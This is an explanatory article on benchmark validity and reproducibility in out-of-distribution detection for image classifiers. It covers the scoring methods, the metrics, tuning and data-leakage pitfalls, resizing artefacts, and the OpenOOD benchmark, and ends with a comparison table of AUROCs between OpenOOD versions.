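# Benchmark validity and reproducibility in out-of-distribution detection research

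## How is an out-of-distribution detector tested and scored?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that belong to none of the classes a machine-learning classifier was trained on. An image classifier with ten classes will assign one of them, often with high confidence, to a photograph of something else entirely. A detector runs alongside the classifier and flags such inputs, so that the system can withhold its prediction or refer the case to a person. Researchers usually motivate the work with medical diagnosis, where a patient may have a disease that was absent from the training data, and with self-driving cars. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which describes a shared benchmark for such detectors, puts the literature at hundreds of papers. Most of this literature concerns images.

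### The parts of one experiment

In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016, usually dated to its 2017 publication at ICLR), Hendrycks and Gimpel set out the experiment that most later work repeats. They started with a neural network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as airplanes, birds and trucks. For in-distribution (ID) images, they used the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, which show the same classes but were not used in training. For out-of-distribution (OOD) images, they used photographs from SUN, a dataset of 397 kinds of scene. A collection used this way is called an outlier set, and the test treats every image in it as OOD, whatever the image shows.

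The remaining parts are a score and a threshold. The score is a single number per image, and a useful score is higher for ID images than for OOD images. The detector accepts images that score at or above the threshold as ID and flags the rest. The detector consists of both the scoring rule and the trained classifier, so the same rule on another network is, strictly, a different detector.

Hendrycks and Gimpel used a score that every classifier already computes. The last layer of the network gives each class i a number fᵢ, the logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

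pᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the largest of these, maxᵢ pᵢ. It is an unreliable measure of confidence. A classifier of handwritten digits had an average MSP of 91% on random noise, and the CIFAR-10 network averaged 72% on the SUN scenes. But the baseline only requires OOD inputs to tend to score lower than ID inputs. A random CIFAR-10 image scored higher than a random SUN image 95% of the time. In a language task with newswire text as ID and weblogs as OOD, the figure was only 61%, where guessing gives 50%.

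The same paper also used the MSP for a different problem, finding the classifier's ordinary mistakes. If the network labels a bird an airplane, the image is misclassified but still ID, so a detector of unknown classes should accept it. Hendrycks and Gimpel describe the ID images in their OOD detection test once as all test images and once as only the correctly classified ones. Misclassified images tend to score low, so leaving them out would make the detector look better.

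*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits this work with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection". The work also made evaluation easier by reusing existing datasets, whereas earlier research on anomalies had often relied on low-quality or proprietary ones. The drawback was that the early outlier sets had been built for other tasks.

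### AUROC, FPR@95 and the choice of the positive class

Two numbers dominate the results tables. Suppose a detector gives these scores to five ID images and four OOD images:

| Score | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | ID | ID | OOD | ID | ID | OOD | OOD | ID | OOD |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random ID image scores higher than a random OOD image. The five ID images and four OOD images form 20 pairs. The ID images at 0.9 and 0.8 each beat all four OOD images, those at 0.7 and 0.6 each beat three, and the one at 0.3 beats only the OOD image at 0.2. The ID image therefore scores higher in 15 of the 20 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 75%. Guessing would give 50%, and perfect separation would give 100%. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores and doesn't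 require a threshold.

FPR@95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, is the share of OOD images that pass as ID at the single threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, so lower is better. Five ID images are too few for a 95% rate, so this example uses 80%. A threshold of 0.6 accepts four of the five ID images and one of the four OOD images, the one that scored 0.75, so the false positive rate is 25%. Choosing the threshold this way requires only ID data, which is a practical advantage because nobody has a representative sample of OOD images in advance.

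The false positive rate, unlike AUROC, depends on which class is called positive. The calculation above treats the ID image as the positive, so a false positive is an OOD image that the detector accepts. One can also call the OOD image the positive, since the goal is to find it, and then a false positive is an ID image that the detector flags by mistake. AUROC is the same either way, because reversing both the scores and the labels leaves every comparison intact. In the toy list, catching three of the four OOD images means flagging everything at 0.5 or below, including the ID image at 0.3, so the false positive rate is one in five, or 20%. This differs from the earlier result, and not only because the target true positive rates differ (80% there, 75% here). At a true positive rate of 100%, accepting every ID image lets in three of the four OOD images (75%), while catching every OOD image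 flags three of the five ID images (60%).

Papers differ on which class counts as positive. Zhang and colleagues use OOD images. Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *No True State-of-the-Art?*, use ID images and report the share of them that the detector flags when it catches 95% of the OOD images. They call this FNR@95 and note that others call it FPR@95. An FPR@95 of 30% may therefore mean that the detector missed 30% of the OOD images or that it flagged 30% of the ID images. The papers that introduced the better-known scores mostly use the first meaning, and FPR@95 has that meaning unless otherwise stated. A third metric, the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), also depends on which class is positive, as well as on the proportions of ID and OOD images. In the CIFAR-10 and SUN experiment, a random detector would have an AUPR of 33% with ID as the positive class and 67% with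 OOD.

### The scores

Later work has mostly kept this experiment and replaced the score. The network's second-to-last layer outputs a list of numbers for each image, called the feature vector h, and the last layer computes the logits from h. The alternative scores use the logits, the feature vector or both. Papers differ on whether a higher score means more or less ID-like, but in the formulas here it always means more ID-like.

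The maximum logit, maxᵢ fᵢ, is the MSP without the softmax. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) proposed it in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* for classifiers with hundreds or thousands of classes, many of which look alike. If a dog could belong to either of two similar breeds, such a classifier splits the probability between them, so the MSP falls towards one half and the detector wrongly flags the dog as OOD. The largest logit can stay high. On CIFAR-10, whose classes are distinct, average AUROC barely changed (90.22% against 90.08%). With Places365, a dataset of scene categories, as ID, the maximum logit raised the average from 76.0% to 85.8%. Much of that gain came from computer-generated blobs, where AUROC rose from 72% to 98%. On real scenes of other kinds, it rose from 61% to 64%.

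Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, combine all the logits instead of taking the largest:

log Σᵢ exp(fᵢ)

This is the negative of what physicists call free energy, hence the name energy score. The logarithm of the MSP equals the maximum logit minus the energy score, and the subtraction cancels the overall level of the logits. A two-class network has an MSP of 0.993 whether its logits are 10 and 5 or 5 and 0, but its energy score drops from about 10 to about 5. Liu and colleagues give a real example in which a CIFAR-10 photograph and a house number from the SVHN dataset had MSPs of 1.0 and 0.99 but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11. Their argument that the energy follows the probability density of the inputs is weaker, because adding the same amount to every logit of an image changes the energy but not the softmax or, therefore, the usual training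 loss. The support for the energy score is mainly empirical and is uneven. Averaged over six outlier sets, FPR@95 fell from 51.0% with the MSP to 33.0% with the energy score. On SVHN and on Textures, a set of close-up patterns, FPR@95 improved but AUROC got worse, so which score is better there depends on the metric.

Other scores measure how far the feature vector lies from the training data. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the average feature vector μᵢ of each class and a single covariance matrix C for all classes, which records how widely the features spread around those averages. The score is the negative Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

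−minᵢ Dᵢ(h), where Dᵢ(h) = (h − μᵢ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (h − μᵢ)

C⁻¹ makes a given deviation count for more in directions where the training features vary little. Lee and colleagues add two refinements, a small perturbation of the input image and a weighted sum of the scores from several layers, with weights fitted on validation samples. With CIFAR-10 as ID and SVHN as outliers, at a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, the MSP caught 32% of the outliers, the plain distance 55%, and the distance with both refinements 96%. A results table that lists only "Mahalanobis" could mean any of these variants. Tajwar and colleagues use only the second-to-last layer because tuning the layer weights requires OOD samples.

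The distance does poorly when the outliers resemble the training classes, as Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, found. They took CIFAR-100, a hundred-class sibling of CIFAR-10, as ID and CIFAR-10 as the outlier set. ID and OOD images differed in about 120 directions of feature space and hardly at all in the rest, but the distance is a sum over all directions, and the uninformative ones swamped the others. Their relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts a background term D₀, the distance to one Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution fitted to all the training data regardless of class:

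−minᵢ [Dᵢ(h) − D₀(h)]

The two terms nearly cancel in the uninformative directions. The Mahalanobis distance's AUROC rose from 75% to 81%, about one point higher than the MSP's.

Both distances rest on the assumption that the features of each class form a Gaussian cloud. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, ran a statistical test of this on a trained network, and the assumption failed. Their k-nearest-neighbour score does without it. They scale every feature vector to length one, z = h / ‖h‖, and take the distance to the k-th closest training image, written z₍ₖ₎:

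−‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖

With k set to 50 for CIFAR-10, the nearest-neighbor detector had a lower average FPR@95 than the Mahalanobis distance on the same network (29.2% against 37.9%). On SVHN, however, the Mahalanobis distance had a much lower FPR@95 (9.2% against 28.0%).

ReAct and ASH modify the activations in a late layer, and the network then computes new logits for a separate output score, such as the energy. *ReAct* (2021) replaces every entry hⱼ of the feature vector with min(hⱼ, c), where the cap c is set from ID data, for instance at the 90th percentile of ID activations. This is meant to trim the excessive activations of OOD images while leaving ID images mostly intact. ASH, from *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022), removes a large portion of each image's activations, using a percentile of that image's own values as the cut-off, and lightly adjusts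 the rest.

*ViM* (2022), short for virtual-logit matching, is a hybrid of features and logits. Training features lie mostly near a subspace with fewer dimensions than the full feature space. The part of h that sticks out of this subspace is the residual r, and a long residual marks an image as unusual whichever class it resembles. ViM multiplies the length of r by a constant α, which matches its average size to that of the maximum logit on ID data, and treats the product as the logit of one extra class standing for "unknown". The softmax probability of that class is the ViM score. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) contains a simpler equivalent, which with its sign reversed reads:

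log Σᵢ exp(fᵢ) − α‖r‖

This score is the energy score minus the scaled residual. Its gain over other scores is smaller when outliers have short residuals, as the nature photographs in the iNaturalist outlier set do.

### Changing the score or changing the network

All of these are post-hoc methods in their basic form, meaning that they apply to an already trained classifier without changing its weights. Training methods alter the network instead. LogitNorm normalises the logit vectors during training to curb overconfidence, and RotPred adds the task of predicting the angle of a rotated image. Zhang and colleagues put methods that train with outlier images in a separate category. The best known of these is Outlier Exposure, which also trains the network on auxiliary images from outside its classes, using a loss that pushes it towards equal probabilities for every class on those images.

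The energy paper shows how much auxiliary images can change the results. Liu and colleagues first applied their score post-hoc and got an average FPR@95 of 33.0% on CIFAR-10. They then fine-tuned the network on CIFAR-10 and web images from 80 Million Tiny Images, using a loss that pushes the energies of the two groups apart. FPR@95 fell to 3.3%, compared with 8.5% for Outlier Exposure with the MSP. The scoring formula did not change, but the fine-tuned network had learned from a large sample of images outside CIFAR-10, so ranking the 3.3% and 33.0% results together compares solutions to different problems.

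### What counts as out of distribution

An image can differ from the training data through semantic shift, where it belongs to a new class, or covariate shift, where a known class looks different because of blur, style or source. Zhang and colleagues count only semantic shift as OOD, so a blurry dog is not OOD if dogs are a known class. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) defines the two shifts using P(X), the distribution of images, and P(C|X), the probability of a class given an image. Covariate shift changes only P(X), and semantic shift changes only P(C|X). The definition of semantic shift is hard to take literally, because adding images of a new class also changes P(X). Many outlier sets also combine the two shifts. The SUN scenes, for example, differ from CIFAR-10 in both subject and source, so a low score could reflect either.

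Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, treat an image as OOD only if no ID class appears anywhere in it, including the background. An outlier set with images that break this rule has ID contamination.

Outlier sets also vary in difficulty. Ren and colleagues call SVHN far-OOD for a CIFAR-10 classifier because its house numbers differ from the training images in both meaning and style. They call CIFAR-10 near-OOD for a CIFAR-100 classifier because the two datasets contain similar things. Zhang and colleagues considered the classes in ImageNet-1K, the standard dataset of 1,000 classes, too diverse for such judgements, so they sorted its outlier sets by how well existing detectors handled them. A near-OOD set for ImageNet is therefore, roughly, one on which the detectors of the time performed poorly.

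Open-set recognition, in which a model classifies known classes and identifies unknown ones, is almost the same task as OOD detection. They differ mainly in how researchers build the test. In OOD detection, researchers typically train one classifier and test it on several other datasets. In open-set recognition, they often split a single dataset, train on some of its classes and hold back the rest, which keeps the covariate shift small but requires a new classifier for every split. Wang and colleagues ran methods from both literatures on both kinds of test and found that methods that did well on one tended to do well on the other.

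### Repeatability, stability and validity

A reported AUROC can mislead in three ways. First, it may not repeat. Applying the same scoring function to the same saved network and images should give the same AUROC, but retraining the network from another random start produces somewhat different features. If the OOD image at 0.75 in the toy list scored 0.55 after retraining, with everything else unchanged, the AUROC would rise from 75% to 85%.

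Stability concerns whether detectors keep the same ranking when the datasets or the classifier change. Even if every figure in a table can be reproduced exactly, the detector that ranks first on one pair of datasets may rank lower on another pair, or when the classifier has a different architecture or training recipe (augmentation, loss, schedule and regularisation). Papers that present a new score usually claim that it ranks above the old ones, and a single experiment is weak evidence for that claim, however many times it is repeated.

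A test is valid if it measures the detection of new classes. Suppose the OOD image that scored 0.75 turns out to have one of the classifier's own classes in the background. The high score was then correct, but the test counted it as a failure. Without that image, the detector ranks 13 of 15 pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 87%. Retraining the network or trying other architectures would not reveal the error, because each new experiment would use the same wrong label.

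## Why could results from different papers not be compared?

Zhang and colleagues surveyed the test datasets used in more than 100 recent papers from the main machine-learning and computer-vision conferences and found no consistent pairing of ID datasets and outlier sets. The same detector can perform very differently on different outlier sets. In experiments by Tajwar and colleagues, the MSP of a CIFAR-10 network had an AUROC of 95.0% on SVHN, a set of house numbers, and 74.3% on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits. A paper that includes SVHN in its average and omits CelebA will therefore report a better figure for the same detector than a paper that does the opposite.

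The separation between OOD detection and open-set recognition also makes results harder to compare, because researchers in each field mostly compare their methods only with others from the same field. An open-set test might take six CIFAR-10 classes as ID and the other four as OOD. Another convention takes a single class as ID and the other nine as OOD. *CSI* (Tack, Mo and colleagues, 2020) introduced a training method that teaches a network to tell images from rotated copies of themselves. Its AUROC was 94.3% in the single-class test. With all ten classes as ID and no class labels, its AUROC was 99.8% with SVHN as OOD, 89.2% with CIFAR-100 and 79.3% with blends of CIFAR-10 images. Any of these four figures could correctly be reported as CSI's AUROC "on CIFAR-10", so that label alone is not enough to compare it with another method.

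### Tuning on the test outliers

Many scores have settings that someone must choose before the test. ODIN, which Liang, Li and Srikant published in 2018, has two. It divides the logits by a temperature T before the softmax, which gives the class probabilities pᵢ(x; T). It also shifts every pixel value by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the largest of these probabilities:

x̂ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ log maxᵢ pᵢ(x; T))

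The score is the largest probability for the shifted image, maxᵢ pᵢ(x̂; T). The shift helps if it raises the scores of ID images more than those of OOD images, and whether it does depends heavily on ε.

Tajwar and colleagues measured how much the choice affects AUROC. For each pair of ID and outlier sets, they tried 44 combinations of T and ε and kept the one with the highest AUROC on that same pair. They also ran ODIN with fixed settings (T = 1000, ε = 0) that require no outliers. With CIFAR-100 as ID and SVHN as the outlier set, tuning raised ODIN's AUROC from 81.2% to 96.2%. The Mahalanobis distance, which has a similar ε, rose from 88.1% to 94.3%, so ODIN scored higher only with tuning. This was an extreme case among the networks trained on full datasets, where the average gain over all 16 pairs was about two points for each method. With only a tenth of the training data, the gain could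 be far larger. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, tuning raised ODIN from 55.5%, below the MSP's 60.5%, to 93.5%.

The table below shows on how many of the 16 pairs one method had a higher AUROC than another. POD is Tajwar and colleagues' own method, which uses the average distance to 20 training images of the nearest class. Tuning applies only to ODIN and the Mahalanobis distance.

| Comparison | Full data, no tuning | Full data, tuning | 10% of data, no tuning | 10% of data, tuning |
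|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN beats MSP | 14 | 14 | 13 | 16 |
| Mahalanobis beats MSP | 14 | 14 | 7 | 10 |
| Mahalanobis beats ODIN | 12 | 11 | 3 | 6 |
| POD beats ODIN | 12 | 8 | 3 | 0 |

With full data, tuning hardly changed the comparison between ODIN and the Mahalanobis distance, because both methods benefited. It had more effect on the comparison between POD and ODIN, where POD won on 12 pairs without tuning but on only 8 with it. A reader who compares one paper's tuned results with another's untuned results is making a comparison that tuning can affect in this way, usually without knowing it.

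Zhang and colleagues list ODIN, the original Mahalanobis method and OpenGAN among the works that chose their settings on test samples. OpenGAN trains one network to generate artificial feature vectors and a second to recognise them, and uses the second as the detector. The list also includes Generalized ODIN, a 2020 method by Hsu and colleagues. That entry is doubtful, because Tajwar and colleagues cite the same work as a precedent for using no OOD data, and its title describes detection "without learning from out-of-distribution data".

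### When is it fair to use known outliers?

Tuning on some OOD data is reasonable if the detector is then tested on a different set of outliers, which the early papers did not do. A hospital may have examples of several diseases that its classifier does not cover, and ignoring them would be wasteful, but it doesn't have examples of the outliers that will arrive next year. Tajwar and colleagues consider the general problem too broad for any method to win consistently, and they suggest access to some OOD samples as one of the narrower settings worth studying. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, similarly advise practitioners to use the widest variety of known outliers they can.

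Shafaei and colleagues built their OD-test around this distinction. It uses three datasets: the ID data, a set of known outliers for choosing the threshold and other settings, and a set of unfamiliar outliers for the test. They ran 308 combinations of datasets for each method and compared the results with 46 conventional tests, in which the known outliers were also the test outliers. They measured accuracy with ID and OOD images weighted equally, so guessing would give 50%.

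An ordinary two-class network trained to separate the ID images from the known outliers gave the clearest result. Its accuracy was almost perfect when the test outliers came from the known set, but averaged 68% on a third dataset. In general, methods with more freedom to fit the known outliers had more inflated scores in the conventional test. ODIN did best on the larger images, but its average accuracy was below 80%. These accuracies aren't directly comparable with the AUROCs above, because they also depend on a threshold, and one that suits the known outliers may not suit new ones.

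The two-class network also weakens the defence for a deployer who has thousands of outliers that resemble future ones. An ordinary classifier already separates these from in-distribution inputs almost perfectly, so a specialised score adds little. The defence is more persuasive when the deployer has a handful of examples, enough to choose ε but too few to train a network.

### Training outliers that share classes with the test outliers

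A similar leak can occur in methods that train on auxiliary outliers, such as Outlier Exposure. If both the auxiliary images and the test outliers include apples, the network can learn to reject apples, and the test then measures ordinary classification instead of the detection of unknown classes. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the first version of OpenOOD, released in 2022 to make evaluations uniform, allowed such an overlap. In *On Challenging Aspects of Reproducibility in Deep Anomaly Detection*, Kirchheim, Filax and Ortmeier (2022) point to a less visible leak, since a pretrained network may already have been trained on the test outliers.

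Training on auxiliary outliers can still give a method an advantage after the classes they share with the test outliers are removed. For OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues took auxiliary images from 597 ImageNet classes that were absent from the test outliers. On CIFAR-100, Outlier Exposure still had the highest near-OOD AUROC of any method, 88.3% against 80.3% for the plain MSP. They attribute this to the similarity between the auxiliary images and Tiny ImageNet, a 200-class set of small images and one of the two near-OOD sets. On the far-OOD sets, Outlier Exposure reached 81.4%, less than the 85.7% of Generalized ODIN, which used no auxiliary outliers.

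### Resized images with visible artefacts

CIFAR images measure only 32 by 32 pixels, so researchers usually have to shrink outlier images from other datasets. Along with ODIN, Liang and colleagues released resized versions of Tiny ImageNet and LSUN, a collection of scenes. Other researchers adopted the files, often under the names TIN-R and LSUN-R. Tack and colleagues found that a faulty resizing operation had left artificial noise in the images.

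To show how much this noise gave away, they built a detector with no neural network. It computes the total variation of an image, the sum of squared differences between neighbouring pixels:

TV(x) = Σ (xᵢ − xⱼ)², over all neighbouring pixels i and j

The detector flags an image when its total variation is far from the average for the CIFAR-10 training images. The table compares the AUROC of this smoothness test with those of two trained detectors. One is an ordinary classifier using the MSP, and the other is a network trained without class labels to predict how far an image had been rotated.

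| Outlier set | Smoothness test | Classifier with MSP | Rotation prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSUN, faulty resizing | 95.7% | 90.7% | 89.2% |
| LSUN, correct resizing | 44.1% | 87.5% | 77.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet, faulty resizing | 90.5% | 88.3% | 90.5% |
| ImageNet, correct resizing | 52.8% | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| SVHN | 85.9% | 88.6% | 97.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 52.1% | 85.8% | 79.0% |

The smoothness test, which uses no information about objects, beat the classifier on both faulty sets but did no better than guessing on the replacements. The fault also distorted comparisons between detectors. Rotation prediction lost 11.5 points on the new LSUN set, whereas the MSP lost only 3.2. Some of these losses may have another cause, because Tack and colleagues also drew the new LSUN images from a different part of the dataset and the new ImageNet images from a different selection of classes.

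The smoothness test detected SVHN images almost as easily, although nobody had reported a processing fault in that dataset. Close-ups of house numbers are presumably smoother than photographs of animals and vehicles.

Tajwar and colleagues also used the faulty versions, in six of their 16 pairs. With CIFAR-100 as ID, tuning improved ODIN on SVHN and the two resized outlier sets, but not on CIFAR-10 and STL-10, which contain ordinary photographs of objects. Tuning may therefore have helped ODIN exploit differences in pixel statistics, though five outlier sets are too few to be sure.

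### Copied baselines and single runs

A paper that proposes a new detector needs results for the old ones, and the easiest way to get them is to copy them from earlier papers. The comparison then also reflects every other difference between the experiments, such as the network and the length of training. Tack and colleagues printed copied results next to their own reruns. In the single-class CIFAR-10 test, the copied AUROCs were 83.3% for rotation prediction and 88.2% for GOAD, another detector based on transformed images. In the reruns, rotation prediction scored 88.4% and GOAD 85.1%, so the order reversed. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the standard deviation over five trials was below one point for every class. The order more likely reversed because the reruns used a ResNet-18, whereas the earlier papers had used other networks.

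Rerunning rival methods can also make a comparison unfair, because researchers may put more effort into tuning their own new method. Kirchheim and colleagues recommend giving each method the same computing budget. Papers can also prepare the data differently. *A Revealing Large-Scale Evaluation of Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Algorithms* (2022) found that several papers had rescaled the features of every dataset, while another had left some datasets unchanged.

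Many papers also reported results from a single training run, although retraining a model can change its AUROC. Kirchheim and colleagues list the order of the training images and low-level graphics-card software among the sources of random variation, in addition to the initial weights. The first version of OpenOOD used one run per method. Tack and colleagues repeated their CIFAR-10 experiments five times but ran the single-class tests on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet only once.

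### Attempts at replication

Kirchheim and colleagues distinguish three kinds of reproducibility. Method reproducibility means the same code gives the same numbers. Results reproducibility means a new implementation gives statistically similar numbers, and inferential reproducibility means the conclusion holds in a different experimental set-up. Published attempts to reproduce work on detectors have had mixed outcomes.

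*Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks* (2020) reports an unsuccessful attempt to compare results with those of Serrà and colleagues, whose detector relied on generative models. Serrà and colleagues confirmed in writing that they had calculated their AUROCs by comparing ID images from the training set with OOD images from a test set. This can exaggerate the separation, because a model may score its training images as more typical than new images of the same kind. Serrà and colleagues could not supply the training code or the models at the time, so nobody could recompute the AUROCs with ID test images.

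Replication was more successful for FCDD, a detector that also marks which part of an image looks abnormal. *[Reproducibility Report] Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2022) replicated its experiments on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and all those on MVTec-AD, a set of photographs of manufactured products with and without defects. It did not cover the original ImageNet experiments.

The reruns in OpenOOD v1.5 also test earlier conclusions, although with different networks and outlier sets. Sun and colleagues' finding that nearest neighbours beat the Mahalanobis distance on CIFAR-10 held up, with far-OOD AUROCs of 93.0% and 89.7%. Lee and colleagues had found the multi-layer version of the Mahalanobis method far better than the plain distance on SVHN, but in the rerun it reached only 73.9%, well below the single-layer version. OpenGAN reached 54.6%, close to chance, with a standard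 deviation of 15.5 points over three runs. Zhang and colleagues chose settings on separate validation outliers from Tiny ImageNet, so the loss of access to the test outliers is a plausible reason for both failures, though the reruns do not isolate it from the other changes.

Some experiments can no longer be repeated exactly because their data are unavailable. For example, Liu and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment took its auxiliary outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, which was withdrawn after criticism of its contents. Kirchheim and colleagues also argue that using more datasets and runs gives stronger evidence for a conclusion but requires more complicated code, which is more likely to contain errors and harder for others to run. They consider inferential reproducibility more important.

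### Which faults persist in 2025 and 2026?

Zhang and colleagues found that the choice of datasets in image papers remained inconsistent even after the first OpenOOD came out. The evidence for 2025 and 2026 comes mainly from neighbouring fields. Klüttermann, Gupta and Müller write in *Evaluating Anomaly Detection Algorithms* (2025) that biased or careless hyperparameter choices still inflate results in anomaly detection generally.

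The most detailed audit concerns detectors that look for unusual graphs, such as molecules with atypical structures. Lu and Yan (2026), in *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels*, examined UB-GOLD, a shared benchmark for this task, and 14 other code bases. Eight of the 14 used test labels to select hyperparameters or a checkpoint (a state of the network saved during training). UB-GOLD's paper disclosed that hyperparameters were tuned on the test data, but not that the code also kept the checkpoint with the highest test AUROC. Later papers have reused UB-GOLD's inflated figures as baselines.

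Lu and Yan then compared checkpoints from the same training runs. Across 12 detectors and nine datasets, the checkpoint with the best test AUROC scored an average of 5.12 points higher than the final one (95% confidence interval 3.97 to 6.24). When they chose the checkpoint on half of the test graphs and measured AUROC on the other half, about half of this gain remained. Someone deploying a detector could legitimately obtain that part of the gain if they had labelled anomalies. The rest came from using the same graphs to choose the checkpoint and report its score. Two detectors, SIGNET and CVTGAD, led under every checkpoint rule, but the order of the others depended on the rule, the hyperparameters and the random seed.

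## What does the OpenOOD benchmark standardise, and what does it leave open?

OpenOOD is a shared collection of code, data and trained networks meant to remove these inconsistencies. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) introduced the first version in *OpenOOD*, bringing 35 methods into one code base and running them on nine benchmarks: four for open-set recognition, four for OOD detection and one for defects in manufactured products. Zhang and colleagues released version 1.5 in 2023 and described it in a journal article in 2024. It covers about 40 methods and concentrates on OOD detection.

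### The four standard benchmarks

| ID dataset | Near-OOD sets | Far-OOD sets | Training outliers | Validation outliers | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | 597 ImageNet classes | 20 classes of Tiny ImageNet | ResNet-18 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | 597 ImageNet classes | 20 classes of Tiny ImageNet | ResNet-18 |
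| ImageNet-200 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | the other 800 ImageNet-1K classes | part of OpenImage-O | ResNet-18 |
| ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | none | part of OpenImage-O | ResNet-50 |

ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet-1K for researchers with less computing power. SSB-hard contains 49,000 images from 980 ImageNet-21K classes outside ImageNet-1K, and NINCO contains 5,879 images that Bitterwolf and colleagues selected by hand. OpenImage-O comes from Open Images, a large collection of everyday photographs. Two other benchmarks add altered images of known classes to the ID images in the ImageNet tests.

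Zhang and colleagues require the training and validation outliers to share no classes with the test outliers. They provide no training outliers for ImageNet-1K because suitable images are hard to find. For CIFAR, they use 1,000 of the 10,000 in-distribution test images for validation and 9,000 for testing. For ImageNet-1K, they use 5,000 in-distribution images for validation and 45,000 for testing.

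All post-hoc methods run on the same classifiers. For the three smaller benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, for 100 epochs (passes through the training data). For ImageNet-1K, they used a pretrained ResNet-50 from the public software library torchvision. They trained each method three times except on ImageNet-1K, where the results come from one network and so have no standard deviation.

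The main results are two AUROCs per benchmark, one averaged over the near-OOD sets and one over the far-OOD sets. Each set has equal weight, so NINCO counts as much as SSB-hard, which is eight times larger.

### Submitting a new method

To add a new post-hoc score to OpenOOD, an author writes a module that turns the classifier's outputs into one number per image. If the score has settings, an automatic search can try a list of values and keep the one with the highest AUROC on the validation images. This search is off by default, according to the README in OpenOOD's code repository.

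The author then loads a network, passes it, the name of the ID dataset and the name of the score to a program called the evaluator, and calls one function. The evaluator downloads the test images and returns the metrics. On the smaller benchmarks, the author repeats this for the three released networks and averages the results. For a training method, the author also has to train the three networks.

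To add a detector to the public leaderboard, its author opens an issue on GitHub and supplies a file of results. In May 2024, the GitHub user rmagesh148 (2024) offered results for a detector called CombOOD in the issue *CombOOD results for OpenOOD Leadboard*. A maintainer asked for the figures as a spreadsheet file, noticed that they came from the v1 benchmark and requested a rerun on v1.5. A co-author then asked where to download ImageNet-200 and which constants to use to normalise the images. The maintainer pointed to the relevant lines of code.

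The maintainer invited the authors to contribute their code but did not require it for entry. The leaderboard can therefore contain figures that only a method's own authors have computed. In this exchange, checking which benchmark the authors had used revealed an error.

### What version 1.5 corrected

OpenOOD version 1.5 separated the training outliers from the test outliers, raised the number of runs from one to three, and added training methods to the ImageNet results. It also changed the positive class from ID to OOD images, so FPR@95 means different things in the original and version 1.5 papers.

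The new training outliers reversed one conclusion. In v1, Outlier Exposure trained on all of Tiny ImageNet and had a near-OOD AUROC of 76.4% on CIFAR-10, below the MSP's 86.9%. Yang and colleagues concluded that extra data seemed unnecessary. With the 597 selected classes in v1.5, Outlier Exposure reached 94.8%, against 88.0% for the MSP. It did poorly in v1 even though Tiny ImageNet was also a test set, an overlap that should have helped. A possible reason is that the training outliers were not purely OOD, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. A network that learns to be unsure about images of its own classes should get worse at recognising them, and with Outlier Exposure, accuracy on CIFAR-100 was only 51.4%, compared with 77.1% for the standard classifier. Yang and colleagues mention a different cause, that they had not tuned the methods for this kind of data.

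On ImageNet, v1 used four near-OOD sets: iNaturalist, OpenImage-O, a collection of species photographs, and ImageNet-O. Its far-OOD sets were Textures, SVHN and the handwritten digits of MNIST. Version 1.5 moved iNaturalist and OpenImage-O to the far-OOD group, kept Textures there, and dropped the rest. The AUROCs of some detectors changed a great deal:

| Detector (ResNet-50) | Near-OOD, v1 | Near-OOD, v1.5 | Far-OOD, v1 | Far-OOD, v1.5 |
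|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 69.3% | 76.0% | 86.2% | 85.2% |
| Energy score | 73.5% | 75.9% | 92.8% | 89.5% |
| ReAct | 79.3% | 77.4% | 95.2% | 93.7% |
| Nearest neighbours | 80.8% | 71.1% | 98.0% | 90.2% |
| ViM | 79.9% | 72.1% | 98.4% | 92.7% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 68.3% | 55.4% | 94.0% | 74.3% |

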